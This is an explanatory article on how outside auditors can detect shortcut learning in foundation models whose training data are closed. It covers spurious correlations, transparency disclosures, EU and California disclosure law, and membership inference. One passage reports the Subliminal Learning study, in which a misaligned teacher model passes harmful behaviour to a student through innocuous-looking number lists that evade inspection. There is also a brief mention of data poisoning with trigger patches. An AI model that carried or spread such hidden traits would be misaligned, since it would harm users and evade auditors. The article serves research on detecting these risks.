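# Auditing foundation models for shortcuts when their training data are closed

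## Shortcuts, closed training data and levels of access

An audit of an AI system is a structured evaluation, often by people outside the company that built it, of how well the system meets a stated requirement. An audit can look for shortcuts, which are decision rules that give right answers for a wrong reason, because an incidental regularity in the training data went along with the right answer. The obvious place to look for such a regularity is the data, but for most large models only the developer can inspect it. An outside auditor therefore has to work from the developer's disclosures and the model itself.

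### From training data to a downstream model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's decision rules come from this process, and nobody writes them by hand. Someone who trains a model to sort bird photographs, for example, supplies pictures and labels but never states what distinguishes a duck from other birds, so the model can learn any rule that reduces the error.

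Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Their examples included BERT and GPT-3, which work with text, and CLIP, which links text and images. Such training mostly relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict one part of the data from another, such as the next word from the words before it. Because no one has to label the data, the corpus (the body of training data) can grow far beyond what a person could read.

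A hospital that wants to find pneumonia on X-rays can fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it a little further on the hospital's own labelled scans. The result is called a downstream model. The hospital knows its own scans but not which regularities the foundation model learned before fine-tuning.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that he relied on subtle changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he could not see the face.

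Machine-learning researchers borrowed his name for models that do well by using unintended cues. They also use the terms shortcut, spurious correlation and confounder, usually without defining them exactly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) aims to provide exact definitions. It starts from a task, which maps input features (pixels, or higher-level attributes such as wing colour) to a target, here the label "waterbird" or "landbird". A *spurious correlation* is a correlation between the target and an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A *shortcut* occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation instead of on the relevant features. Spurious correlations are thus a property of the data, and a model trained on such data has a shortcut only if it relies on one of those correlations.

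Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, and a spurious correlation can still be real and strong. Waterbirds do appear on water more often than landbirds, but the background is spurious when the task is to classify birds. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's plumage would be spurious. An auditor therefore needs to know the intended task, which is fairly easy to identify for a bird classifier and much harder for a foundation model with thousands of uses.

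Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label and to occur with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, since an irrelevant feature can accompany a label in every case. The broader definition is safer for an audit. The narrower one excludes perfect spurious correlations, which are among the worst cases because they leave no counterexample in the data.

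Steinmann and colleagues also split spurious correlations by origin. A *world-induced* correlation exists before anyone collects data, as with waterbirds and water. A *sampling-induced* correlation comes from how people gathered the data. For example, if every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, a model trained on that collection can classify by signature, even though signatures have no natural connection to the type of bird. Most such correlations get in by accident, for example through careless web scraping. Others are deliberate. An attacker may poison the data so that a small coloured patch triggers a chosen output, and researchers plant shortcuts in test datasets so that they know the right answer in advance.

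The difference in origin matters a great deal when the corpus is closed. General knowledge of birds can lead an auditor to suspect the background but not the signature, because the signature correlation exists only in the collection. A model has a *hidden data dependency* when it relies on a regularity that nobody outside the developer has been told about. Sampling-induced correlations are the most likely source of the hidden dependencies that no outsider would think to test for.

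### Why models take them

The term *shortcut learning* goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which applied it to several failures that researchers had treated as unrelated. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. Another case involves BERT on a dataset of natural-language arguments, where the word "not" was enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance.

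Models learn shortcuts partly because their tasks are loosely specified. The bird classifier receives images and labels but no description of what defines each type of bird, and training rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them. Language models are usually trained to predict the next word, which is an even looser proxy for what users later want from them. Steinmann and colleagues note that text-to-image models also reproduce regularities in their data against the user's wishes, and that some associate poverty with dark skin even when the prompt asks for something else.

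A loose task is harmful mainly because training favours some of the rules that satisfy it over others. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which is known as simplicity bias, and a patch of blue is easier to pick up than the shape of a beak. Ye and colleagues add that standard training minimises the *average* error over all examples. If the background nearly always predicts the label, a rule based on it removes nearly all of that average error, and the few examples where the rule fails barely affect it. Steinmann and colleagues also point to cases where the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, so the shortcut predicts the label better on the available data.

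More data does not reliably prevent shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues observed that large real-world datasets usually still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, because a systematic bias in how the world looks, or in how people photograph it, grows with the dataset.

### Why an ordinary test does not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually test a model on examples that they randomly held back from training, so the test examples follow the same distribution as the training examples. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training set, but not against one that relies on shortcuts, as a small calculation shows.

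Take 1,000 bird images, of which 950 have the background that matches the label: waterbirds on water, landbirds on land. The other 50 are mismatched. Now consider a rule that uses only the background and ignores the bird. A random test split of 200 images will contain about 190 matched and 10 mismatched ones, and the rule gets all of the matched images right and all of the mismatched ones wrong:

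0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%

A rule that uses only the bird and errs on one image in twenty, whatever the background, also scores 95%. The overall score therefore can't distinguish it from the background rule, which ignores the bird. The difference shows on the mismatched images, where the background rule scores 0% and the bird rule 95%. On a test set with equal numbers of matched and mismatched images, the background rule would fall to 50%, no better than chance.

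Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, ran this experiment with real networks. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in the dataset, called Waterbirds, show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained for 300 passes over the data reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had learned something about birds, but it still relied heavily on the background.

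The gap was much wider after a single pass over the data, with accuracy at 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group. These figures are close to those calculated above for a rule that uses only the background, which fits the idea that networks learn the simple rule first. In both cases, the average alone would have given little warning of the low accuracy in the worst group.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested categories. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, only some of those also pass a test drawn from the same distribution, and of those, only the intended solution keeps working on data that differ systematically from the training set. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the ordinary test but fail on the different data. In a toy example, they trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the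 image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

On this account, people recognise a shortcut by the failure it causes. Steinmann and colleagues define a shortcut by the features a model uses, so one can be present before anybody has seen it fail. An auditor needs this broader definition because the aim is to find the shortcut before it causes a failure at the new hospital.

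Sagawa and colleagues could report accuracy for each group in Waterbirds because they had built the dataset and knew the background of every image. To construct a test that reveals a shortcut, an auditor must already suspect which feature to vary. An auditor with the training data can at least search them for suspicious regularities, while one without them needs another way to identify features to test.

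### Open weights are not open data

A *closed corpus* is training data that people outside the developer cannot inspect. A model can have a closed corpus even if anyone may download its weights. People commonly call such models "open", which is misleading because the weights do not come with a list of the training data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their main models. Training data was among the topics on which the companies were most opaque. Developers of open models scored higher than the others as a group, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Only 20 of the indicators concern data, so an overall score of 30 does not measure data openness, but it does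 show that a developer can publish a model's weights and disclose little else. Legal duties to disclose have begun to change what developers publish, but these disclosures describe the training corpus without providing access to it.

Developers who fine-tune a foundation model may know every example in their fine-tuning set and still have no access to the pretraining data. Steinmann and colleagues regard it as unsettled what happens to shortcuts across pretraining and fine-tuning. Some studies suggest that broad pretraining makes models more robust, while others suggest that this robustness may not survive fine-tuning.

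### Three levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, observe outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (documentation, source code, training data and other material about how the developer built and deployed the system). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, but agrees that full access to the model typically does not include the training data.

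For the search for shortcuts, three levels are enough.

| Access level | What the auditor can use | What this allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Responses to inputs of the auditor's choice | Testing a suspicion by changing the input | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
| Weights as well | Also the values inside the network, and the ability to fine-tune it | Searching for internal features that drive an output; altering the model | Llama 3 (Meta) |
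| Training data as well | Also the examples the model learned from | Counting how often a feature accompanies a label; tracing a fault to its source | The bird classifier that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds |

The bird classifier is a small research model, and much of the firm evidence about shortcuts comes from models like it, whose training data the researchers assembled themselves. The levels of access are also less strictly ordered than the table suggests. Someone can have a dataset without having the weights of the model trained on it, and Casper and colleagues treat information about the data as a separate kind of access rather than a stronger form of white-box access.

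*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but stress how much the findings depend on which inputs the evaluator thinks of. A system can, for instance, pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. Both points apply to shortcuts. If an auditor swaps the background behind a bird and the label changes, that is good evidence that the model depends on the background, and the auditor can obtain it without the weights. But the auditor had to think of testing backgrounds first, and there is no obvious limit to the number of other features that might need testing.

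### What an explanation technique can answer

An *explanation technique* is a method for identifying which inputs, concepts or internal features an output depended on. The best-known kind for images produces an attribution map, a heatmap of the regions that contributed to one prediction. If the map for a "waterbird" prediction highlights the lake but not the bird, the auditor can suspect a shortcut without first guessing which feature to test. This makes explanation techniques attractive when the corpus is closed.

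Explanations describe what a model's output depended on. They do not show how many training images had waterbirds on water, whether that pattern came from nature or from careless data collection, or whether there were any counterexamples. Answering those questions requires searching the corpus. But an auditor with the full corpus could count thousands of spurious correlations and still not know which ones the model had turned into shortcuts, so explanations would be useful even with complete data access.

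An explanation also doesn't settle whether the dependency is a fault. Steinmann and colleagues found that many detection methods still leave that decision at least partly to people. A highlighted lake is easy to judge, but a highlighted patch of lung tissue requires a radiologist, who may also be unsure. They also found that methods based on explanations rely on the assumption, often unstated, that the explanation technique can reveal the shortcut.

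## What an audit loses without the data, and what disclosure gives back

An auditor who holds the training data can count how often a feature accompanies a label, split a model's results by the source of each example, look for the rare examples that break a correlation, and retrain the model without the suspect data. All four checks need the data itself or records that only its owner keeps. Developers publish some information about their training data, partly because the European Union and California now require it, but auditors can do very little of this checking with what is published.

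### Counting features against labels

Counting is the simplest check, and an auditor can do it without already suspecting a particular shortcut. A program can go through every word, metadata field or image property in a corpus and list those that occur almost only with one label.

Verma (2026) did this in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* for the ISOT corpus, which researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. The corpus combines 21,417 genuine Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Detectors routinely score above 98% on it, which is suspicious because deciding whether a claim is true usually takes evidence from outside the text.

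Verma found the agency's name in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so about 170 genuine articles lack the name and about 9 fake ones contain it. A rule that calls an article genuine whenever it contains "(Reuters)" would misclassify fewer than 180 of the 44,898 articles, an accuracy of 99.6%.

Each article's metadata includes a subject field, and the two subjects of the genuine articles never appear on fake ones. Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and it labelled every held-out article correctly. The corpus therefore contains a perfect spurious correlation between subject and label. If a detector had access to the subject field, a high score is no evidence that it can judge an article's text.

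Most of the corpus behind a foundation model has no labels of this kind. The equivalent is to count how often one thing in the data occurs with another that the model must predict, such as an occupation with a pronoun or a style of photograph with a caption. A program can still do the counting, but someone has to choose which pairs to check from an enormous number.

### Splitting results by source

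If a model has learned to recognise where an example came from, as the pneumonia classifier did with hospitals, its accuracy will often differ between sources. Researchers exposed a fault in PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images and text, by splitting its results by source. This check requires a record of each example's source, which often only the people who assembled the data have.

ISOT has no field for the publisher, so Verma used subjects as a stand-in, training on some and testing on others. Verma measured how well each classifier ranked fake articles above genuine ones using average precision, on which 1 is perfect. The best simple classifier, which adds up one weight per word or word pair, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that Verma fine-tuned on the same articles, fell further, from 1.0000 to 0.8711. DistilBERT is the larger model and had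 scored higher on an ordinary random test, so it seems to have used its extra capacity to learn the shortcut more precisely.

DistilBERT's failure did not show up in tests on the subjects it was trained on. Verma scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the model flags. F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects and 0.2592 on the new subjects. Part of the drop occurred because only 12% of the articles in the new test set were fake, so the model's cut-off no longer suited the mix. After Verma restored the original proportion of fake articles, F1 was still only 0.69, against 0.94 for the simple classifier.

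Splitting the articles by date instead of subject revealed almost nothing. The simple classifier's average precision fell only to 0.9964, presumably because publishers kept the same house style throughout the period. An auditor has to split by the variable behind the shortcut, but without records of the source, the auditor has only stand-ins, and splitting by one of them may change several things at once. Verma acknowledges that the subjects track topic and time of collection as well as publisher.

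### Finding the examples that break the correlation

The 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set are examples of this kind. An auditor with the corpus can find these images and check whether the model misclassifies them. A developer who wants to correct the model can then give them more weight in training.

In ISOT, the roughly 180 articles that break the link between the agency's name and the label would serve the same purpose. But every genuine article comes from Reuters, so no article breaks the link between *publisher* and label. Verma points out that the corpus alone therefore can't solve the problem. A rule that detects false claims and a rule that detects Reuters house style can fit the training data equally well, so the data give no basis for preferring the first.

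An auditor who finds no counterexamples therefore knows to bring in data from elsewhere. Verma tested the ISOT-trained models on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. All three models ranked the statements little better than chance, and all were less accurate than answering "real" every time. The change of format may explain some of the failure, since LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average 415, but the result is still very poor for models that scored almost perfectly on ISOT.

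### Retraining without the suspect data

Counting shows what a model could have learned, and counterexamples show where it fails. To test the cause, the auditor removes the suspect examples or features, retrains the model in the same way, and compares it with the original.

Verma's first classifier read only titles and article text and had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles lowered this to 0.9814. The duplicates mattered because 19% of the test articles had also appeared word for word in training. Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights. These included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "featured" and "getty", which come from image credits on websites. The retrained classifier still reached 0.926, because the classifier had been relying on a whole style of writing rather than a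 short list of words that could be removed.

A model retrained without a feature can learn a substitute, so a small drop in its score does not show that the original model ignored that feature. An auditor who deleted only "(Reuters)" before retraining and saw little change in the score might conclude that the name was harmless, even though a classifier trained with it could still depend on it heavily.

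Retraining a foundation model is also expensive. Verma's experiments with simple classifiers took about twelve minutes on one processor, but Wan and colleagues quote IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model, a small one by current standards, cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Few outside auditors could repeat such a run even with the whole corpus, so the people who can use this check on foundation models are mostly the developer and those willing to draw conclusions from a much smaller copy.

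Verma's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only one corpus. But the corpus and the code are public, so anyone can repeat the counts, which outsiders can't do with a closed corpus.

### Data that show no sign of what they teach

Even with access to the training data, auditors could miss some of what a model learned from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data even when inspecting that data reveals no trace of it.

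The researchers gave a language model a preference, for example by instructing it to love owls. This "teacher" then continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

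A harmful trait passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which is known to make some models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists. The student still gave harmful answers to roughly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of an ordinary teacher. Other language models that examined the lists could not reliably detect the trait.

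The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the trait is not in the numbers as a meaning any reader could extract. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher has moved a small step away from them. A small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, will then move the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, leave it where it was.

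A fondness for owls is a hidden data dependency rather than a shortcut, since it doesn't produce right answers to any task. Most of the four checks would fail to detect it, because an auditor has no visible feature to count or counterexample to find. Retraining without the number lists would remove the trait, but the lists look harmless, so an auditor would have no reason to try. Knowing which model wrote the lists and how its developer had trained it would help an auditor more than the data would, and a developer could disclose this without releasing any training examples.

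### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 using yes-or-no indicators. In the third edition, from 2025, twelve indicators cover how the company acquired its data, including the five largest sources of each kind (public, licensed, human-written, synthetic and so on), and three cover how it processed the data. Another five cover properties of the data: size, languages, subject areas, whether any third party has direct access, and whether the description is detailed enough for an outsider to rebuild the corpus.

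Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their main model as of May 2025. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced or revised all but 9 of the 100 indicators, deliberately made several stricter, and scored a different group of companies. However, some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

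The scores on data are so low that the change of method hardly matters. Companies earned an average of 31% of the points for data acquisition and 15% for data properties. Eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned none of the five points for data properties, and only IBM earned all five. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't rule out for any of these models the kind of duplication that Verma found in ISOT.

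### The European template

The EU AI Act requires some of these disclosures by law. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's near-equivalent of foundation models, must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's powers to enforce it began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

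| Part of the template | What the provider has to state | Possible use in a search for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model version, any model it derives from, release date; for each type of data, a size band; kinds of content, languages, latest collection date | Shows which products share a base model and may share its faults |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, meaning those above 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data; a general description of the rest | Gives the auditor datasets to download and search |
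| Private datasets | Whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders; a description of other private data, with names only where these are already public | Indicates a kind of source, but rarely the source itself |
| Crawled websites | Names of the crawlers, period of collection, kinds of sites, and the top 10% of domains by volume (less for small companies) | Gives the auditor sites to sample |
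| User data | Whether the provider trained on users' interactions with its models or other services | Suggests biases from a particular group of users |
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider trained on AI-generated data, and which models produced it | Suggests traits that a teacher model may have passed on |
| Other sources | A description of anything not covered above | Varies |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Shows in general terms what filtering took out |

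The Commission designed the template mainly for copyright holders and other people with rights in the data, and it is too coarse for counting. For example, the middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two corpora in the same band can differ in size by a factor of 10,000. But a fully completed template would give an auditor useful leads, especially the domain list and the names of the models that generated the synthetic data.

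Few providers seem to have completed it fully. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the summaries when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39 summaries, evaluated 38 of them, and believes another 20 models should have one. It mostly gave grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades are preliminary and use the lab's own scale, so the specific gaps in the summaries are easier to judge than the grades.

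No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires it. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. Because Common Crawl periodically publishes new collections, an auditor cannot tell from the name alone which pages the model was trained on. Google used one document to cover whole families of models, even where the models differed considerably, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that revealed differences within a family. Some providers described filtering steps with phrases such as "may use", which makes it unclear whether they applied those steps to the model in question.

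Coverage is also uneven. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a published summary. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download, had none.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, and reaches back to releases from 2022 onwards. The developer must publish a high-level summary that covers twelve topics. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains, these include:

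- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for the number;
- copyrighted, licensed and personal material;
- cleaning and processing, with the reasons for it;
- dates of collection and first use;
- any use of synthetic data.

The law does not require a list of individual works. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

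xAI, the developer of Grok (now called SpaceXAI), sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. xAI, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), asked the court to suspend the law on three grounds. It argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets without payment is an unconstitutional taking of property, that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that nobody can tell from the text how much detail a summary needs. Consumers, on its account, care how a model performs and would gain little from the information, while competitors would get a guide to building a rival.

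California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, that they help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations may come from, and that they can stay general enough to protect trade secrets. Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reports that the state called transparency to the public an important governmental interest. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that a few large companies otherwise control what the public can learn about these systems.

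In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, without making a final ruling on whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives the public facts that help it choose between models. He therefore applied a less demanding test than the "strict scrutiny" xAI wanted. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret, but found xAI's claims too abstract because the company had not shown what was distinctive about its own datasets.

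xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports, and they cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

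The climate decision may indicate the outcome. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations, but blocked the requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks. AB 2013 looks closer to the requirement the court allowed, since a developer knows what it put into its own model. Legal experts told Transformer, for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger California's and New York's safety-disclosure laws.

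### Why developers keep the data secret

xAI's competitive argument has some force. If two companies have similar computers and similar methods, an unusual source of good data may be the main thing that separates their models, and a rival who learns of the source can try to obtain it too. The argument is weaker against a summary as general as the ones that companies have published so far. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs under AB 2013 without going to court.

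Legal risk is probably just as important. Wan and colleagues cite copyright litigation as a reason developers don't disclose their data, and mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in one such case. A detailed list of sources would make further lawsuits easier to bring. Contracts with data suppliers may also forbid disclosure, and publishing a corpus that contains personal information would harm the people in it.

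Most of these are reasons against *publishing* the data. They count for much less against letting an auditor run searches on the developer's own machines under a confidentiality agreement and take away only the results. The auditor could still count, split by source and search for counterexamples. The legal risk would remain, since a court might order the auditor to hand over the findings, and the developer would have to trust the auditor. IBM's full score for data shows that a company can disclose much more about its data than its competitors do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value a documented corpus more than consumers do.

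### One summary against the four checks

OpenAI's California summary shows what an auditor gets in practice. According to Popular AI, it groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into broad sources: public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as around 2018.

An auditor cannot use that description for counting or for finding counterexamples, because it contains categories and no examples. It helps a little with splitting by source. An auditor could assemble test material that resembles each category, such as published articles and users' chat messages, and compare the model's performance on them. But the categories are so broad that a difference could have dozens of explanations, and the summary doesn't link them to particular models. It also identifies nothing specific enough to leave out when retraining.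 The mention of synthetic data raises the question of which models produced it. Cloud and colleagues' results make that question worth asking, but the auditor would have to ask OpenAI.

A more specific summary could reveal more. If the developer of a fake-news detector trained on ISOT had to list its sources, the list would contain Reuters and a number of flagged outlets. From that one line, without access to the articles, anyone who knew that the detector sorts articles into genuine and fake could guess that the labels follow the publishers, and could test that guess with false articles in Reuters style.

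This works because ISOT has two labels and a short list of sources. A foundation model has a vast number of sources and no fixed set of labels, so a list of its sources will seldom point to one shortcut. The most useful entry would be the exact name and version of a public dataset, because an auditor could then download it and count features or search for counterexamples in at least that part of the corpus. The auditor still would not know what the developer filtered out or how often the developer trained the model on each part. If the developer gives no name or version, the auditor can only test the model itself for signs that a given item was in the corpus.

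## Inferring the contents of the corpus from the model

Training on a text usually makes a model assign that text a slightly higher probability. Researchers use this and similar traces to infer what a model's corpus contains. Their methods differ in what they can be used to find out and in the kind of access they require.

| Method | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this document in the data? | The probability the model assigns to each token; for stronger versions, similar models trained without the document |
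| Dataset inference | Was this collection in the data? | Usually token probabilities, plus similar documents known to be outside the data |
| Order test | Did this benchmark leak into the data? | Token probabilities, plus the benchmark in its published order |
| Tokenizer analysis | How much of the data was code, or French? | The tokenizer's list of merges, plus sample text of each kind |
| Extraction | Can the model reproduce this text? | Outputs; for systematic measurement, usually the weights |
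| Training-data attribution | Which training examples lie behind this output? | The corpus and, for some methods, the weights |

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its token probabilities, and some developers also return these probabilities through their online services. Researchers who have the weights can sometimes identify the topic of the model's fine-tuning data from its activations, the values inside the network as it processes text.

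### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it for classifiers that an outsider can only query. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between examples it was trained on and new ones.

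The simplest test for a language model uses the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. A low loss is weak evidence on its own, because a string of clichés will have a low loss whether or not it was in the corpus. Stronger tests therefore compare two explanations of the observed loss:

Λ(x) = p(ℓ | model trained with x) / p(ℓ | model trained without x)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the text x, and each p is the probability density of that loss over many imagined training runs. A ratio above 1 is evidence that x was in the training data, and the tester calls x a member if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate the two densities, the tester trains reference models, some with x and some without, and records their losses on x. Other tests need less compute because they skip the reference models and adjust the loss for how predictable the text is, measured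 for instance by how much a file-compression program can shrink it.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that a test flags 5% of the documents that were in the corpus (its true-positive rate, TPR) and 1% of those that were not (its false-positive rate, FPR). The probability that a flagged document really was in the corpus also depends on π, the share of members among the candidates:

P(member | flag) = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

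If half of 10,000 candidate documents are members of the training set, a test that flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members will flag 250 members and 50 non-members, so a flagged document has an 83% probability of being a member. If only 1% of the candidates are members, the same test will flag 5 members and 99 non-members, and the probability drops to about 5%. An auditor of a closed corpus doesn't know what share of the candidates are members.

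The absence of a flag is even less informative. In the first case, 4,750 of the 9,700 unflagged documents are members, so a missing flag lowers the probability of membership only from 50% to 49%.

### Results on language models

Researchers often summarise such tests by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and a public training corpus called the Pile. No test had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub.

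They give two main reasons. First, developers typically train on an enormous corpus only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. The tests did better on models whose developers had repeated the data several times. Second, non-members can share much of their text with members, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In Wikipedia articles that the Pile's creators had held back from training, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

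Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but their benchmarks contained a shortcut. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Old and new articles use different words, so a test could succeed by estimating an article's date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, built by other researchers, that only counted words and had no access to the language model. The classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published test on that benchmark.

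Wang and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing Pythia partway through its training. They used text the model had already been trained on as members and text scheduled for later in training as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the corpus, the two groups had the same mix of topics and dates. The word-counting classifier's performance fell to chance, and none of the six published tests did significantly better than chance on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

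Results on newer models are a little better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, more than the best test's advantage over guessing.

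These tests might have done badly only because they did not use reference models. To check this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models and ran a full likelihood-ratio test on models of up to about 1 billion weights. The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition helped here too, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Most of their experiments used 128 reference models per test, and an outside auditor could hardly afford to train even one for a large commercial model.

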